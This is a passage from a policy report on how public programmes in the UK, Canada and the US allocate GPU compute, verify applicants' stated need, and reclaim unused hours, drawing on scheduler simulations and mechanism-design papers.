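Zachariadis and colleagues also ran four experiments on simulated clusters. They asked British operators for job records, but none could release any on workable terms before the project ended, so they used public records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in the United States, for June 2022 to May 2023. Anvil was too lightly used in the months they chose to put a scheduler under pressure, so they generated artificial jobs with a similar mix and packed them more closely together. The main tests simulated a machine with 38,400 ordinary processor cores, so the results do not cover GPUs.

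The first experiment varied the scheduler's priority weights and found no setting that was best on every measure. Among the best compromises, the share of cores in use ranged only from 86.5% to 87.4%, but the average wait ranged from 342 to 380 minutes. An applicant's waiting time therefore depends partly on administrators' choices, which is another reason not to accept a long queue as proof of need.

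A separate search that looked only for the shortest wait got no lower than 966 minutes, nearly three times the wait the broader search achieved on what the report describes as the same kind of workload. Either the workloads differed or the narrower search missed much better settings, so the two sets of numbers shouldn't be compared.

The second experiment compared ordinary scheduling rules with an ideal schedule built with advance knowledge of every job. Slowdown is a job's time from submission to completion divided by its running time, so 1 means no waiting.

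| Rule | Cores in use, artificial load | Average wait, artificial load | Average slowdown, artificial load | Average wait, real Anvil records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | 76.6% | 83.5 minutes | 1.76 | 2.3 minutes |
| First come, first served | 75.5% | 112.7 minutes | 4.11 | 4.4 minutes |
| Priority by job size | 73.7% | 81.1 minutes | 1.86 | 2.3 minutes |
| Tuned weights | 73.7% | 82.8 minutes | 2.05 | not reported |

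Two simple rules produced slightly shorter waits than the benchmark. This is possible because the benchmark minimised a different quantity (a weighted total of the time jobs spent in the system) and the software stopped before proving that it had found the best schedule.

With the real Anvil records, about 25% of the cores were in use under every rule, and the results barely differed between rules. The simulator uses the number of cores each job requested and how long it ran, so this 25% is closer to a measure of occupancy than of computation. Users have little reason to exaggerate on a system this quiet, because almost every job starts within minutes. An allocator can therefore learn little from honest-looking requests made during low demand about how people will behave when capacity runs short.

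The third experiment shortened the running times of 20% of the jobs. The average wait fell from 222 to 195 minutes, and many unchanged jobs also started earlier or later because the scheduler re-ranked the queue. When the simulator kept the original order, the average wait fell further, to 173 minutes. So the running time of one user's jobs affects how long others wait. But the experiment changed how long jobs actually ran, not only the running times users reported. It shows that accurate information could matter, but it doesn't measure how much harm padded requests do.

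The gap to the ideal schedule was also much larger here than in the second experiment. With full information, the average wait before the change was 89.5 minutes instead of 222. The claim that simple rules come close to the ideal therefore holds for one tuned setting on one workload.

In the other half of this experiment, each of 500 jobs had a deadline and a scientific value. The benchmark finished all of them on time. The ordinary rules finished about 340 and achieved 65% to 68% of the value, even though their average waits were about half as long.

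The fourth experiment simulated two separately run systems for 30 days, one mostly idle and the other busy. Without sharing, jobs waited 127.8 minutes on average. When a broker sent each job to whichever system would finish it first, the average wait fell to 4.0 minutes, but 5,974 jobs went from the idle system to the busy one. A more cautious rule, which moved a job only if it saved enough time and the receiving system had room, reduced those transfers to 1,748 but raised the average wait to 9.0 minutes.

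| Rule for moving jobs | Average wait | Jobs from idle to busy system | Jobs from busy to idle system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 127.8 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Earliest finish | 4.0 minutes | 5,974 | 13,402 |
| Earliest finish, with a cost for moving | 18.9 minutes | 739 | 22,466 |
| Protect the receiving system | 9.0 minutes | 1,748 | 8,751 |

The drop from 127.8 to 4.0 minutes shows how much users could gain if an allocator knew where the idle machines were. It isn't evidence about false claims, because the broker could see each system's actual unfinished work. The cautious rule gives up only about 5 minutes of that gain. It could also make holders more willing to admit to spare capacity, because they would have less reason to fear that outside jobs would crowd out their own users. Zachariadis and colleagues did not test whether it would, or measure the harm to local users.

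When both systems had heavy workloads, sharing still cut the average wait from 133.8 to 51.3 minutes, because they were seldom busy at the same moment. The simulation did not include the time needed to copy data between sites, which could cancel much of the gain for jobs with large datasets.

All the results under heavy load come from artificial jobs, and each number comes from a single run, so the differences of a few minutes between the better rules could easily be noise. The drop from 127.8 minutes to under 20 is large enough that the direction is probably right, at least for small jobs that can run anywhere.

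### Paying holders to reveal capacity

An allocator can also reward truthful claims instead of penalizing false ones. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Repurchasing Contract Design for Efficient Utilization of Computing Resources*, consider a cloud provider that wants to buy back GPUs its customers have rented but don't use. Customers hide how many of their GPUs are idle and how much they value keeping them. The provider publishes a menu of contracts, each with a number of GPUs to return and a payment, and every customer picks one or declines.

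Payments must make returning all idle GPUs at least as profitable as returning only some. Suppose a customer has 300 idle GPUs and values keeping each one in reserve at $1 an hour. If the provider offers $150 an hour for returning 100, the customer can gain $50 an hour by reporting only those. The provider must therefore offer at least $350 an hour for all 300, or the customer will hide the other 200. With the right prices, the provider learns the true number without an inspection.

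Deng and colleagues assume that the provider knows from past transactions how common each type of customer is. Dai and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since the past records may come from people who were already misreporting. The scheme also fits a commercial cloud better than a public programme. If a programme gave compute away and then paid applicants for whatever they returned, they would have a reason to request too much.

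maryam and mike (2026), in *Capacity oracles*, propose a way to find out how much spare capacity suppliers have. Their setting is a blockchain network that pays many independent suppliers to run computing tasks. Past work shows what the suppliers did but not how much more they could have done. A capacity oracle is a procedure that estimates this total. It works in three steps:

1. Each supplier states how much capacity it has.
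2. With a small probability, the network sends a supplier enough work to fill all the capacity it claimed. If customers haven't supplied enough work, the network invents some.
3. A supplier that completes everything receives its costs plus a reward that grows with the size of its claim. One that falls short receives nothing.

A supplier does best by stating its true capacity, because it fails the test if it claims too much and earns a smaller reward if it claims too little.

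The scheme fails if a supplier can register the same machines under many names. Each name has its own chance of being tested, and the supplier loses nothing if some of them fail. The proposal therefore requires a deposit for each name, which the network keeps if the supplier doesn't deliver.

Even a large deposit does not prevent overclaiming when the reward is proportional to the size of the claim. Suppose a supplier with 100 GPUs registers 1,000 names with one GPU each, in a network that tests 5% of names at a time. About 50 of its names are tested at once, and almost never more than 100, so the supplier almost always passes while claiming ten times what it owns. Maryam and Mike fix this by making the reward grow faster than the claim. If the reward is the square of the size, one claim of 100 GPUs can earn 10,000, while 100 claims of one GPU can earn only 100 in total.

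The testing rate still matters. In one calculation, with a testing rate of 1.7%, a supplier did best by registering 44 names, each claiming a fifth of its real capacity, which overstated its total almost nine times. At 3.4%, it did best by being honest. With squared rewards and a deposit of eight times the cost of running the supplier's full capacity, the network had to spend about 20% of the cost of running everything at full capacity. For the 4,096 GPUs in the earlier example, that would pay for about 1.8 million GPU-hours over 90 days. With very small deposits, the cost rose towards 100%, which is no better than testing everyone all the time. Using real customers' jobs as tests can reduce the cost.

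Allocators of frontier compute usually know who the holders are, so fake names are a smaller problem. But a holder could offer the same idle chips to several allocators. If each tested the chips on a different day, the holder would pass every test. To catch this, the allocators would have to test at the same time, which resembles a variant that maryam and mike suggest, in which the network tests all suppliers at once.

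Their other assumptions are harder to meet. They treat compute as one interchangeable product with a publicly known cost, but frontier compute is neither interchangeable nor publicly priced in this way. They also assume that checking the finished work costs nothing and that each supplier's capacity is fixed. A commenter on the post noted that owners with irregular AI workloads may want their machines back at any time, so their capacity keeps changing. The evidence comes from calculations, not a trial with real suppliers.

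The scheme can't find hidden chips either, because a holder that wants to look short of compute will not enter.

### Why utilisation targets invite pointless work

Allocators may reward high utilisation because it is easier to measure than need. DiRAC, a British computing service for physics and astronomy, reviews awards whose use falls below 50% or 80%, depending on the award's size. This threshold catches people who forgot about their award, but it also gives everyone else a reason to keep the chips busy.

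If a programme renews awards only for teams whose GPUs average more than 80% utilisation, a team at 60% could improve its software, which might take months, or run a useless loop overnight. Stricter measures make such a loop harder to write, but a team that retrained last year's model would still score well on streaming-multiprocessor activity, power draw and even FLOP utilisation, because the chips would be training a model.

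The pointless work uses electricity and occupies chips others could have used. It also hides the spare capacity the allocator was trying to find. Deng and colleagues report that some customers who rent compute already use more of it than necessary on non-essential tasks, which makes it hard for providers to see real demand.

A utilisation target can also penalise a team for making its software more efficient. A team that receives 1 million GPU-hours and then finds a way to finish in 400,000 will look as though it asked for too much, so keeping the old software may be safer. High utilisation can also accompany worse results. In the experiment with deadlines, the schedule that finished all 500 jobs on time kept 61% of the cores in use, while first come, first served kept 82% in use and finished only 341 jobs on time.

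Evidence of output helps because the allocator can compare the hours a team used with the hours similar projects needed. Two teams might each use 1 million GPU-hours and report 90% utilisation, so the utilisation figures alone would not distinguish them. If one produces a model that similar projects trained with 900,000 hours, its use looks reasonable. If the other produces a model that similar projects trained with 200,000, the allocator can ask how the team used the other 800,000 hours. The team may have run a legitimate series of failed experiments, but it now has to show them.

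Zachariadis and colleagues recommend reporting at least one measure of outcomes alongside utilisation. They quote a facility director as saying that the amount of science from an allocation is "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used". Some valuable projects need little compute, others fail after using a lot, and results may appear long after the award has ended. Ranking applicants by output per GPU-hour would favour safe projects with quick results, and teams could split one result into several to raise their count. Output is more useful for deciding which awards to question than for deciding who should receive the next one.

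## What applicants must show before approval

An allocator can compare a team's output with similar projects only after the team has produced some, so it has to base its first decision on what applicants write about themselves. The total they request can be large. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), published by Sovereign AI, the government unit behind the Sovereign AI Fund, reports that British startups requested 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours if they all ran without a break for a year. The startups asked for roughly 17 months of the entire machine. The announcement promotes the programme, and its figure counts what applicants requested, which may be more than they needed.

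### What each programme asks for

Startups backed by Sovereign AI share the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's group of public AI supercomputers, with universities and other organisations. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, runs most of the routes for getting time on AIRR. The table compares the AIRR routes with Canada's annual Resource Allocation Competition and the first call of the NAIRR Pilot, the trial version of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource.

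| Route | Size of award | What applicants must show about need | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | Nothing beyond relevance, planned outputs and policy fit | One member of the delivery team |
| AIRR Rapid Access, for small firms (2025 rules) | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | That access would add value | One member of the delivery team |
| AIRR Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | That the hours are appropriate and justified, plus a trial on AIRR | Two specialist reviewers |
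| AIRR AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Previous GPU use, and that progress depends on more compute | Other applicants |
| Sovereign AI startup route (round closed) | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | A "material compute requirement" | Not published |
| Canada's competition (2026–27 round) | At least 25 reference-GPU-years | A technical justification, past use and available funding | Technical staff and a separate peer committee |
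| NAIRR Pilot, first call (2024) | No fixed size | Need, with an estimate and supporting data | Staff of the participating sites |

The largest AIRR route has a stricter test of need than the smaller ones, but the test is loosely worded. *AI open access call*, the government's guidance for that route, requires applicants to show "previous use of GPU compute" and that the progress of their research depends on getting more. The 2026 instructions to reviewers, *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, repeat those words without saying what counts as proof, so one applicant might attach usage logs and another might write a paragraph. Reviewers then give the whole application a single rating of one to five stars. Three stars means it meets most of the criteria to an acceptable level, so a proposal with excellent science and thin evidence of need can still earn three.

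None of the open access call's four published criteria covers the size of the request. Applicants enter the number of hours on an online form that assessors do not score. The Innovator route had such a criterion, although its largest award was about a ninth the size of the open access call's. A team that needs 300,000 GPU-hours and asks for 600,000 could meet all four criteria, and the request would be challenged only if a reviewer noticed the excess.

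AIRR tests readiness mainly through deadlines. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* sets out the Gateway rules, under which a team must use its hours within three months and can't defer the start once it has the award. The open access call also doesn't allow significant delays. A team whose data or software isn't ready loses part of its award, and this test takes less work than asking reviewers to predict who will be ready.

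The Digital Research Alliance of Canada asks for more detail. Its *RAC application guide* measures requests in reference GPU units (RGUs), which weight each chip by its performance. One Nvidia H100 counts as 12.2 RGUs and an older A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory as 4.0, so the minimum request of 25 RGU-years is about two H100s for a year, or 18,000 GPU-hours. Applicants must justify the amount, describe the experiments they would run with it and report what they achieved with any public compute in the past year. A group that left much of its last award unused must explain why. Reviewers also look for funding, because a team with no money for staff may be unable to use a large award.

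In the United States, the NAIRR Pilot limited its first request form to three pages. Applicants had to estimate their core, node or GPU-hours and break the total down by computation. They also had to state which systems they had recently used, at what scale, and how soon they could start. Staff from several computing sites read the proposals, and the programme expected projects to finish within six months.

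### From a benchmark to a number of GPU-hours

The best written evidence for a large request is a scaling benchmark, a series of short runs of the real program on increasing numbers of chips. The applicant records how much work the program does per second in each run. Parallel efficiency is the work per second per chip in a given run, divided by the same figure for the run with the fewest chips. It falls as a job uses more chips, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging results.

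Suppose the 3,072-GPU job from the earlier example trains a language model on 10.08 trillion tokens (the word fragments such models read). The applicant's benchmark gives these invented results.

| GPUs | Tokens per second | Parallel efficiency | Time for the whole run | Reserved GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 384,000 | 100% | 304 days | 5,600,000 |
| 1,536 | 750,000 | 98% | 156 days | 5,734,400 |
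| 3,072 | 1,440,000 | 94% | 81 days | 5,973,333 |
| 4,608 | 1,843,200 | 80% | 63 days | 7,000,000 |

The GPU-hours in the last column are the tokens to process, divided by the speed, multiplied by the number of GPUs. The smallest block uses the fewest GPU-hours but takes ten months. With 3,072 GPUs, the run uses 7% more GPU-hours and finishes 223 days sooner. With 4,608, it finishes another 18 days sooner but uses about a million more GPU-hours, so an applicant who wanted the larger block would need a good reason to finish sooner.

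The applicant asks for 90 days instead of 81 to allow for failed chips, restarts and saving progress. That brings the main run to the 6,635,520 GPU-hours in the earlier example. A half-hour benchmark can't justify the extra nine days, because few chips fail in half an hour. Logs from an earlier long run could justify them, if the applicant has such logs.

Suppose the project also needs 400,000 GPU-hours for small experiments and testing the finished model, for a total of 7,035,520. The applicant already has 256 A100s that will be idle for the whole 90 days, or 552,960 GPU-hours. Subtracting those directly from the total would leave 6,482,560, so even the main run would stop two days early.

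That subtraction is wrong for two reasons. The A100s are slower, and by Canada's weights their 552,960 hours are worth about 181,298 H100 hours, if H100s are the chips the applicant wants. They are also in another building, so they can't join the 3,072 chips on one fast network. They can run the small experiments, which leaves 218,702 hours of that work for the allocator to cover. The justified request is 6,635,520 + 218,702 = 6,854,222 GPU-hours.

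Canada's weights are averages, so a particular program may run better or worse on an older chip than the average. Zachariadis and colleagues report that the computing grid serving the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, has replaced its general benchmark with real experiment software, which gives results reproducible to better than 1%. An allocator could likewise ask applicants to run their own programs on the chips they already have.

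The benchmark also shows whether the applicant needs 3,072 GPUs or just prefers them. The earlier holder had 2,796 free chips that it could have concealed. If those chips were the same model as the requested GPUs and on one network, the main run would take about 99 days on them. The correct award for that run might then be zero GPUs, unless the applicant could explain why it can't wait the extra nine days.

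The applicant normally runs the benchmark itself and can choose flattering settings. Canada's technical staff judge efficiency and scalability from the application and can question the applicant, but the guide doesn't require them to repeat the measurements. AIRR handles small projects better, because UKRI offers Gateway awards for benchmarking before a larger request. Four half-hour runs at the sizes in the table would use 4,992 GPU-hours, about half of one Gateway award. The operator would have to clear 4,608 of Isambard-AI's chips for the biggest run, which it may not be willing to do for a newcomer, but it would then have its own record of the result.

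Neither the British nor the Canadian programme could grant this request. AIRR offers each project at most 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would keep 3,072 GPUs busy for 19 days. Canada's 2025 competition had GPU capacity equivalent to about 1,600 H100s running all year. These rules were made for projects much smaller than a frontier training run, and an allocator of frontier compute would lose more from each false claim.

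### Existing access, parallel applications and work already done

Non-duplication covers whether the applicant already has capacity that would do the job, whether it has asked another allocator for the same thing, and whether somebody has already done the work. The programmes cover each question only partly.

The open access call comes closest to asking what compute applicants already have. One criterion requires a high degree of ambition, novelty "and/or" an opportunity that would not be possible without AIRR, so an ambitious project can satisfy it without showing that the applicant lacks machines. The NAIRR Pilot asked which systems a team had recently used, but under the heading of team preparedness, so a long list counted in the applicant's favour. Canada tells researchers not to apply if its free service would meet their needs, and asks about unused awards on its own machines. Its guide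 has no equivalent rule for chips that a group owns or rents elsewhere.

British businesses face an indirect check through subsidy law. They have to declare their subsidy history and all eligible project costs, and the compute award can cover only part of those costs. For experimental development, the limit is 45% for a small firm and 35% for a medium-sized one. A small firm that wants compute worth £450,000 must therefore show at least £1 million of project costs and fund the other £550,000 itself. This makes padding a request expensive, because a larger award requires the firm to spend more. Academic organisations are exempt, and the rule doesn't reveal idle chips, so a company with many of them and a large budget would still pass easily.

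AIRR checks for some parallel applications. A small or medium-sized firm can't be considered under both the open access call and the Sovereign AI route. UKRI's notice for the open access call, *AIRR compute opportunity*, limits each person to leading one application. An organisation can submit any number, so two teams in one company could request hours for the same model under different leaders. Gateway applicants can file any number of requests as long as each stands alone. In Canada, a researcher can lead only one research group application at a time but can be a partner in several others.

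These limits apply within one national programme. None of the rules requires applicants to list requests pending with a foreign programme, a cloud company or a private donor. This gap may grow as public programmes start giving out commercial capacity. According to *Cloud access call*, AIRR took applications in July 2026 for credits that researchers can spend with approved cloud providers. A team could request both those credits and a provider's own research credits for the same work. Electricity networks face a similar problem with duplicate connection requests.

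Allocators would need to share pending applications to catch duplicate requests before making an award. Canada already publishes the leader, project title, summary and resources of each successful application, and the NAIRR Pilot undertook to post names, titles and abstracts. Other allocators could search those lists, but they cover only awards. Applicants have reason to keep their pending requests secret, since a research plan may be valuable to a rival. Allocators could therefore exchange only the applicant's identity, the dates, the number of chips and a short description, and ask for more when two entries look alike.

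**Work already done.** Reviewers of the open access call consider novelty, and Gateway applicants must explain what is new in their use of AI, but a new scientific question may still require a computation that somebody else has already run, such as training a standard model before adapting it. Canada's reviewers ask whether the proposed experiments are necessary and sufficient to answer the research question, so they have grounds to object to a needless repeat. None of the rules requires applicants to search for existing models or datasets.

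An allocator could ask applicants to name the closest existing model or result and explain why it doesn't meet their needs. Repeating old work can be legitimate, because researchers may need to check a published result or know exactly what data went into a model. The NAIRR Pilot required all project results to be open and publishable, so later teams can reuse them and later reviewers can find them.

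Many of these answers rely on statements that nobody verifies. The holder that conceals 2,796 free chips could truthfully show years of GPU use, a good benchmark and a real research project. Its only false statement would be that it couldn't do the work without public compute, and the reviewer would have no records to check that against. A signed list of every GPU the applicant owns, rents or has received from another allocator, with the dates each is free, would at least make any omission a specific false claim. The allocator could then check a sample of the list.

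### Separate technical and scientific review

Judging whether research is worth doing takes different skills from judging whether it needs 500,000 GPU-hours, and Canada separates the two. Technical staff check that the applicant has chosen a suitable machine, that the software is available there, that the program scales and that the amount requested is reasonable. They can ask the applicant for more information and expect a reply within 48 hours. A committee of researchers in the same field scores the project, basing 70% of the score on the methods and the justification for the resources, and 30% on the team's ability to manage the work.

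The competition seldom rejects anyone, and the score mostly affects how much an applicant receives. Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reported an average score of 3.9 out of 5 that year, and applicants needed only 2.1 to receive CPU time. For GPUs, the allocator also considers the technical justification, evidence of previous GPU use, the research area and the size of the group. Researchers asked for 43,862 reference GPU unit (RGU) years and received 13,673, or 31%. Capacity had tripled since 2024, while demand had nearly doubled.

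Even with both reviews, Canadian applicants in most cases request more GPU capacity than they use. The same report attributes this to difficulty estimating their needs, not to dishonesty, and gives no percentage. The cuts also give applicants a reason to exaggerate. A group that needs 100 RGU-years and expects to receive 31% of its request would have to ask for about 320. The technical reviewers may catch some of this, and the scaling depends on each application's score, so a group can't be sure how much to add.

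Zachariadis and colleagues found that British facilities run cycles lasting several months, and concluded that manual review limits the growth of these services more than hardware does. Operators told them that allocation reviews took 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, the physics and astronomy service, assesses about 67 applications per round and judges scientific merit and computational justification independently. Zachariadis and colleagues call this "double jeopardy" because an application can fail either test.

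It is unclear whether the 60 to 100 hours cover a whole round or a single application. If they cover a round of 67 applications, each gets 54 to 90 minutes, which is modest for an award that may be worth a great deal. If they cover a single application, a round would take 4,020 to 6,700 hours, or about two and a half to four people working for a year. The first reading seems more plausible for a small public service, but an allocator planning its own process should time its reviewers instead of using this figure.

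Canada raised its minimum request in 2024, partly to reduce the number of applications. Submissions fell from 707 to 670, then rose to 702 the next year. Canada also gives certain renewals only a technical review, so more than 100 volunteer experts don't have to read the same project again.

The AIRR open access call uses distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Each applicant reads up to five proposals from a different pool, so their scores don't affect their own ranking. The guidance advises reviewers to write at least 250 words of feedback in total. UKRI rejects the applications of people who miss the deadline or misuse the system. Distributed review saves the funder from recruiting outside experts, but it gives the work to applicants, many of whom will receive nothing. An applicant who spends two hours on each of five proposals contributes ten hours.

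Distributed review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, is quick. UKRI's call closed on 17 July 2026 and the earliest projects could start on 24 August, while Canadian applicants who met the November 2025 deadline waited until spring 2026 for an answer. But applicants are less expert at judging large computations than Canada's technical staff, and UKRI warns that they may review work from outside their own discipline. They also can't ask questions and have to record an unclear benchmark as a weakness, so an honest team that explains its needs badly may lose to one that writes well. The published process has no separate technical review, although UKRI and the government's business department make the final decision.

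UKRI also sorts applications into three tiers and can award resources partly at random within the top and middle tiers. Polished claims then help an applicant reach a higher tier but have less effect on who wins within it. This makes sense if reviewers can recognise strong proposals but can't rank them precisely.

### Newcomers, incumbents and fast routes

If an allocator requires a record of GPU use before granting access, researchers without GPUs can't qualify. Zachariadis and colleagues found that the burden falls hardest on early-career researchers without an established supervisor or local software support, and on fields such as biology, medicine and the social sciences that have only recently begun to need large machines. Their evidence is interviews with seven organisations and a survey with ten responses, mostly from people who support users. It makes these barriers plausible but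 can't show how many good applicants give up.

Past use also helps incumbents in ways that have little to do with need. A Canadian group with an award can report a year of results from it, and evidence of earlier GPU use counts towards the next allocation. Eligible groups can renew with a short progress report, while a new group has to write a full application of up to ten pages and compete against them. Past use shows that a team can run its software, but, as the previous section described, a team can easily keep chips busy without doing anything useful.

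Dropping the requirement for evidence would cause other problems. Canada advises researchers to start using GPUs before they apply, because otherwise they can't estimate their needs. A newcomer's guess may be several times too high or too low, and an overestimate on a request for a million GPU-hours takes time from other applicants. The evidence is useful, provided newcomers have an affordable way to produce it.

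Neither AIRR's Gateway route nor Rapid Access requires a benchmark or proof of earlier use. For Gateway, a member of the delivery team gives each application a light review, and UKRI aims to provide access about a month after submission. When resources are short, applicants for this route who have never used AIRR come first. Under UKRI's November 2025 rules, Rapid Access offers small firms up to 20,000 GPU-hours within two months. In Canada, any researcher with an account can use spare GPU time without an award, but has to wait behind those who have one.

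UKRI expected applicants to the Innovator route to have used a Gateway award already, but newcomers could still apply. It treated their first month as a trial and held back the full award until they had shown that their plans were feasible and would scale. I would trust that evidence more than a written record of earlier use, because the trial runs on the allocator's own machine. The newer open access call accepts previous GPU use in general, so someone who has only used a university cluster can qualify, but UKRI may have no logs of its own to check.

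Mistaken approvals on the fast routes waste little compute. One open access award of 1.4 million GPU-hours is as large as 140 Gateway awards, so UKRI would lose less by granting dozens of unnecessary small requests than by granting one unnecessary large one. However, researchers can submit any number of standalone Gateway requests, so they could avoid the stricter review by splitting a large request. Five Gateway requests would add up to the minimum size of the open access call. Priority for first-time users makes splitting harder when capacity is short, and UKRI could go further by adding up each person's awards before deciding which rules apply.

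Running a fast route also costs little. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend one for small, exploratory and early-career requests across Britain's research computing. Their first planning estimate is that it would need about a third of one person's time and £30,000 a year. They would control the route through monitoring rather than review, so it would work only if operators record how recipients use each small award.

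## Metering awarded compute and taking back what is unused

Once an award starts, the allocator can monitor the team's compute use instead of relying on its application, because the jobs run on a machine that the allocator owns or pays for. Ex-post verification means comparing, after the award, what a team requested with what it used. Low use shows that the team overestimated its needs or wasn't ready. High use is harder to interpret, since a team can use up an award whether or not it needed one.

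### Four records of one job

If an Isambard-AI user asks the scheduler for two GPUs for 24 hours and the job finishes in nine, the scheduler's log shows 48 GPU-hours requested and 18 taken. The user asked for about 2.7 times what the job needed.

An allocator that looks only at bills won't see when a user has padded a request with extra time. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Accounting*, the centre, which runs Isambard-AI, charges in node hours for the chips it sets aside and the time the job runs. Each node has four GPUs, so the charge for this job is 4.5 node hours, and the 15 hours the user requested but didn't need are free. Padding still makes the user wait longer, because a long request is harder to schedule. Near the end of a project, it can also keep a job from running at all, because a job won't start unless the project has enough hours left to cover the full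 request.

A bill can also overstate GPU use. The centre bases its charge on GPUs, processor cores or memory, whichever the job takes the largest share of on the node. If the same job had taken all 288 of the node's processor cores, it would have been charged nine node hours, or 36 GPU-hours, although it used only two of the four GPUs. The charge is reasonable because nobody else could have used the other two, but the allocator would be wrong to count it as 36 GPU-hours of work.

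Neither record shows whether the two GPUs computed anything. If the program stalled after an hour and sat idle for the other eight hours, the log and the bill would look the same. Only chip counters would show the difference, and not every service collects their readings centrally. IRIS, for example, provides computing for British particle physics, astronomy and national research facilities. Bauer reported in *RSAP Update* that in late 2023 it had no central accounting for GPUs, though most of its cloud providers could supply some figures.

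IRIS requests, allocates and accounts for compute on ordinary processors in cores, although the work one core can do varies by at least a factor of three (King, 2026, *IRIS RSAP 2025*). A project that moved to faster cores could finish the same work with a third as many, and then appear to have exaggerated its needs.

The last record is the account's history, which adds up these figures over months and years. Isambard-AI's portal breaks down each project's use by month and by member. IRIS applicants describe how they used its resources over the past year, and Bauer says this helps make their forecasts credible to reviewers. One overestimate may be bad luck, but an allocator with five years of records can see whether a team overestimates every time.

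### Hours that expire

An idle GPU-hour can't be stored for later. When an allocator takes back unused time, it cancels the team's claim on future hours so that someone else can use them. Bristol warns that the machine will be overloaded if many projects save their hours until just before the projects end. The *AI open access call* has an indicative budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. If its winners saved 4 million of those hours for the last month, they would need the entire machine for about 31 days.

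DiRAC divides each compute award into quarters. Under UKRI's *DiRAC Resource Allocation Committee Facility Time Opportunity (RAC19)* (2026), teams must use their hours in the assigned quarter and can't carry any over, though applicants can ask for an uneven spread across quarters if they justify it. DiRAC tracks awards in an accounting system called SAFE, where leftover time expires automatically when its period ends, according to EPCC's *safe for managers*.

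DiRAC also reviews projects that use too little. In *Optimising RAC and system usage*, a set of slides for DiRAC users, Basden says he emails any project that uses less than 80% of its allocation in a quarter, or less than 50% for small projects. Projects that fall short for two quarters in a row without a valid reason go to the committee that awards the time. Under UKRI's 2026 rules, which give no percentages, these cases go to the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the research council behind DiRAC, which may ask the team to give up part of its remaining award. Valid reasons include technical problems, illness, bereavement and caring responsibilities. If a team has no valid reason, reviewers mark down its later applications.

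Zachariadis and colleagues describe these thresholds as tests of "utilisation", but Basden compares usage with the allocation. British facilities almost always charge for reserved time, so an idle reserved chip probably counts as used.

Basden's slides also describe a trial on DiRAC's machines in Durham. Halfway through the quarter, leaders of projects heading for heavy under-use received an email offering to let them hand time back so that it would no longer count against them. Most ignored the offer and then under-used their allocation. A few handed time back, which Basden considers a success. The slides don't include numbers, but the response suggests that most leaders either didn't read the email or weren't worried about the penalty.

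He also proposed letting projects carry half of their unused hours into the next quarter, to avoid an end-of-quarter rush and the "needless jobs" that come with it. As an operator, he has presumably seen people run pointless work to avoid losing hours, which theory predicts when an allocator rewards high use. UKRI's 2026 rules still don't allow carry-over.

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is more lenient about monthly use. On Isambard-AI, unused hours normally stay available until the project ends, when the team loses whatever is left. Some awards set a minimum usage for each month or quarter, and teams lose the hours they don't use in time. The *AI open access call* imposes usage quotas on successful projects but doesn't give their size.

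Under the closed Innovator route, UKRI tested teams earlier, asking for evidence before it released a full award. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* gives the example of a project having used at least 10,000 GPU-hours, which takes 14 GPUs running for a month.

How strict an operator needs to be depends partly on its goals. Zachariadis and colleagues report that DiRAC considers 85% to 90% utilisation an economic necessity. Electricity takes about £2 million of its £5.5 million annual operating budget. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Resource Management Model* instead prioritises quick access to small amounts of compute over total utilisation. Some chips on Isambard-AI are therefore idle because waits are kept short, which doesn't show that UKRI awarded its hours badly.

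### Rules that rely on judgement or a formula

IRIS has no published percentage. According to *RSAP Process*, a page on IRIS's older website, a panel examines the previous year's accounting figures, and a project's use of its last allocation may affect the size and nature of the next. IRIS told Zachariadis and colleagues that it considers both under-use and over-use. Bauer says that IRIS won't withdraw resources that a project is using, so an established project can plan several years ahead. A project that used too much in the past may therefore keep its allocation as long as it continues to use it.

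A panel can also recognise honest mistakes. Jackson (2021), in *IRIS Resource Review*, attributed under-use of one part of the service to lower demand than its users had expected, and Bauer reports that GPU use was below predictions in IRIS's early days. In both cases the original claims of need were too high, but not necessarily dishonest.

American centres tend to use formulas. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, takes back half of any shortfall from planned use. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* gives the example of a project with 1,000 node hours that planned to use 250 in the first quarter but used only 50. It loses 100, half of the 200 it planned to use but didn't. NERSC treats GPU and CPU time separately, so heavy use of one can't offset light use of the other, and it considers exemptions only for the first quarter.

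*Resource Allocation Reductions* explains that NLR, another US national laboratory, compares use with the plan for the year to date after each of the first three quarters. A busy second quarter can therefore make up for a slow first one, which can't happen at DiRAC. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Annual Allocations* describes awards based on the previous 12 months' use. This corrects exaggerated requests, but it also gives a team that wastes hours this year a stronger case for more next year.

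The US research programme ACCESS gives researchers credits that they exchange for time on particular machines. According to *ACCESS allocation management*, the Zwicky Transient Facility's notes for members of its astronomy project, researchers can turn unused time back into credits. Someone who booked too many hours on one machine therefore has a reason to return them early, because they can use the credits on another. For the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) says that teams can request an extension, which depends on available resources and the project's scope. An extension helps a team that started late, but it also keeps the hours reserved for longer.

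### An award of 1 million GPU-hours

Suppose a team receives 1 million GPU-hours, the most one AIRR call offered per project, to use over a year. It reserves 900,000 of them, and its chips' streaming-multiprocessor (SM) activity adds up to the equivalent of 400,000 hours with every block of cores working.

| Measure | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the award reserved | 900,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 90% |
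| Utilisation divided by occupancy | 400,000 ÷ 900,000 | 44% |
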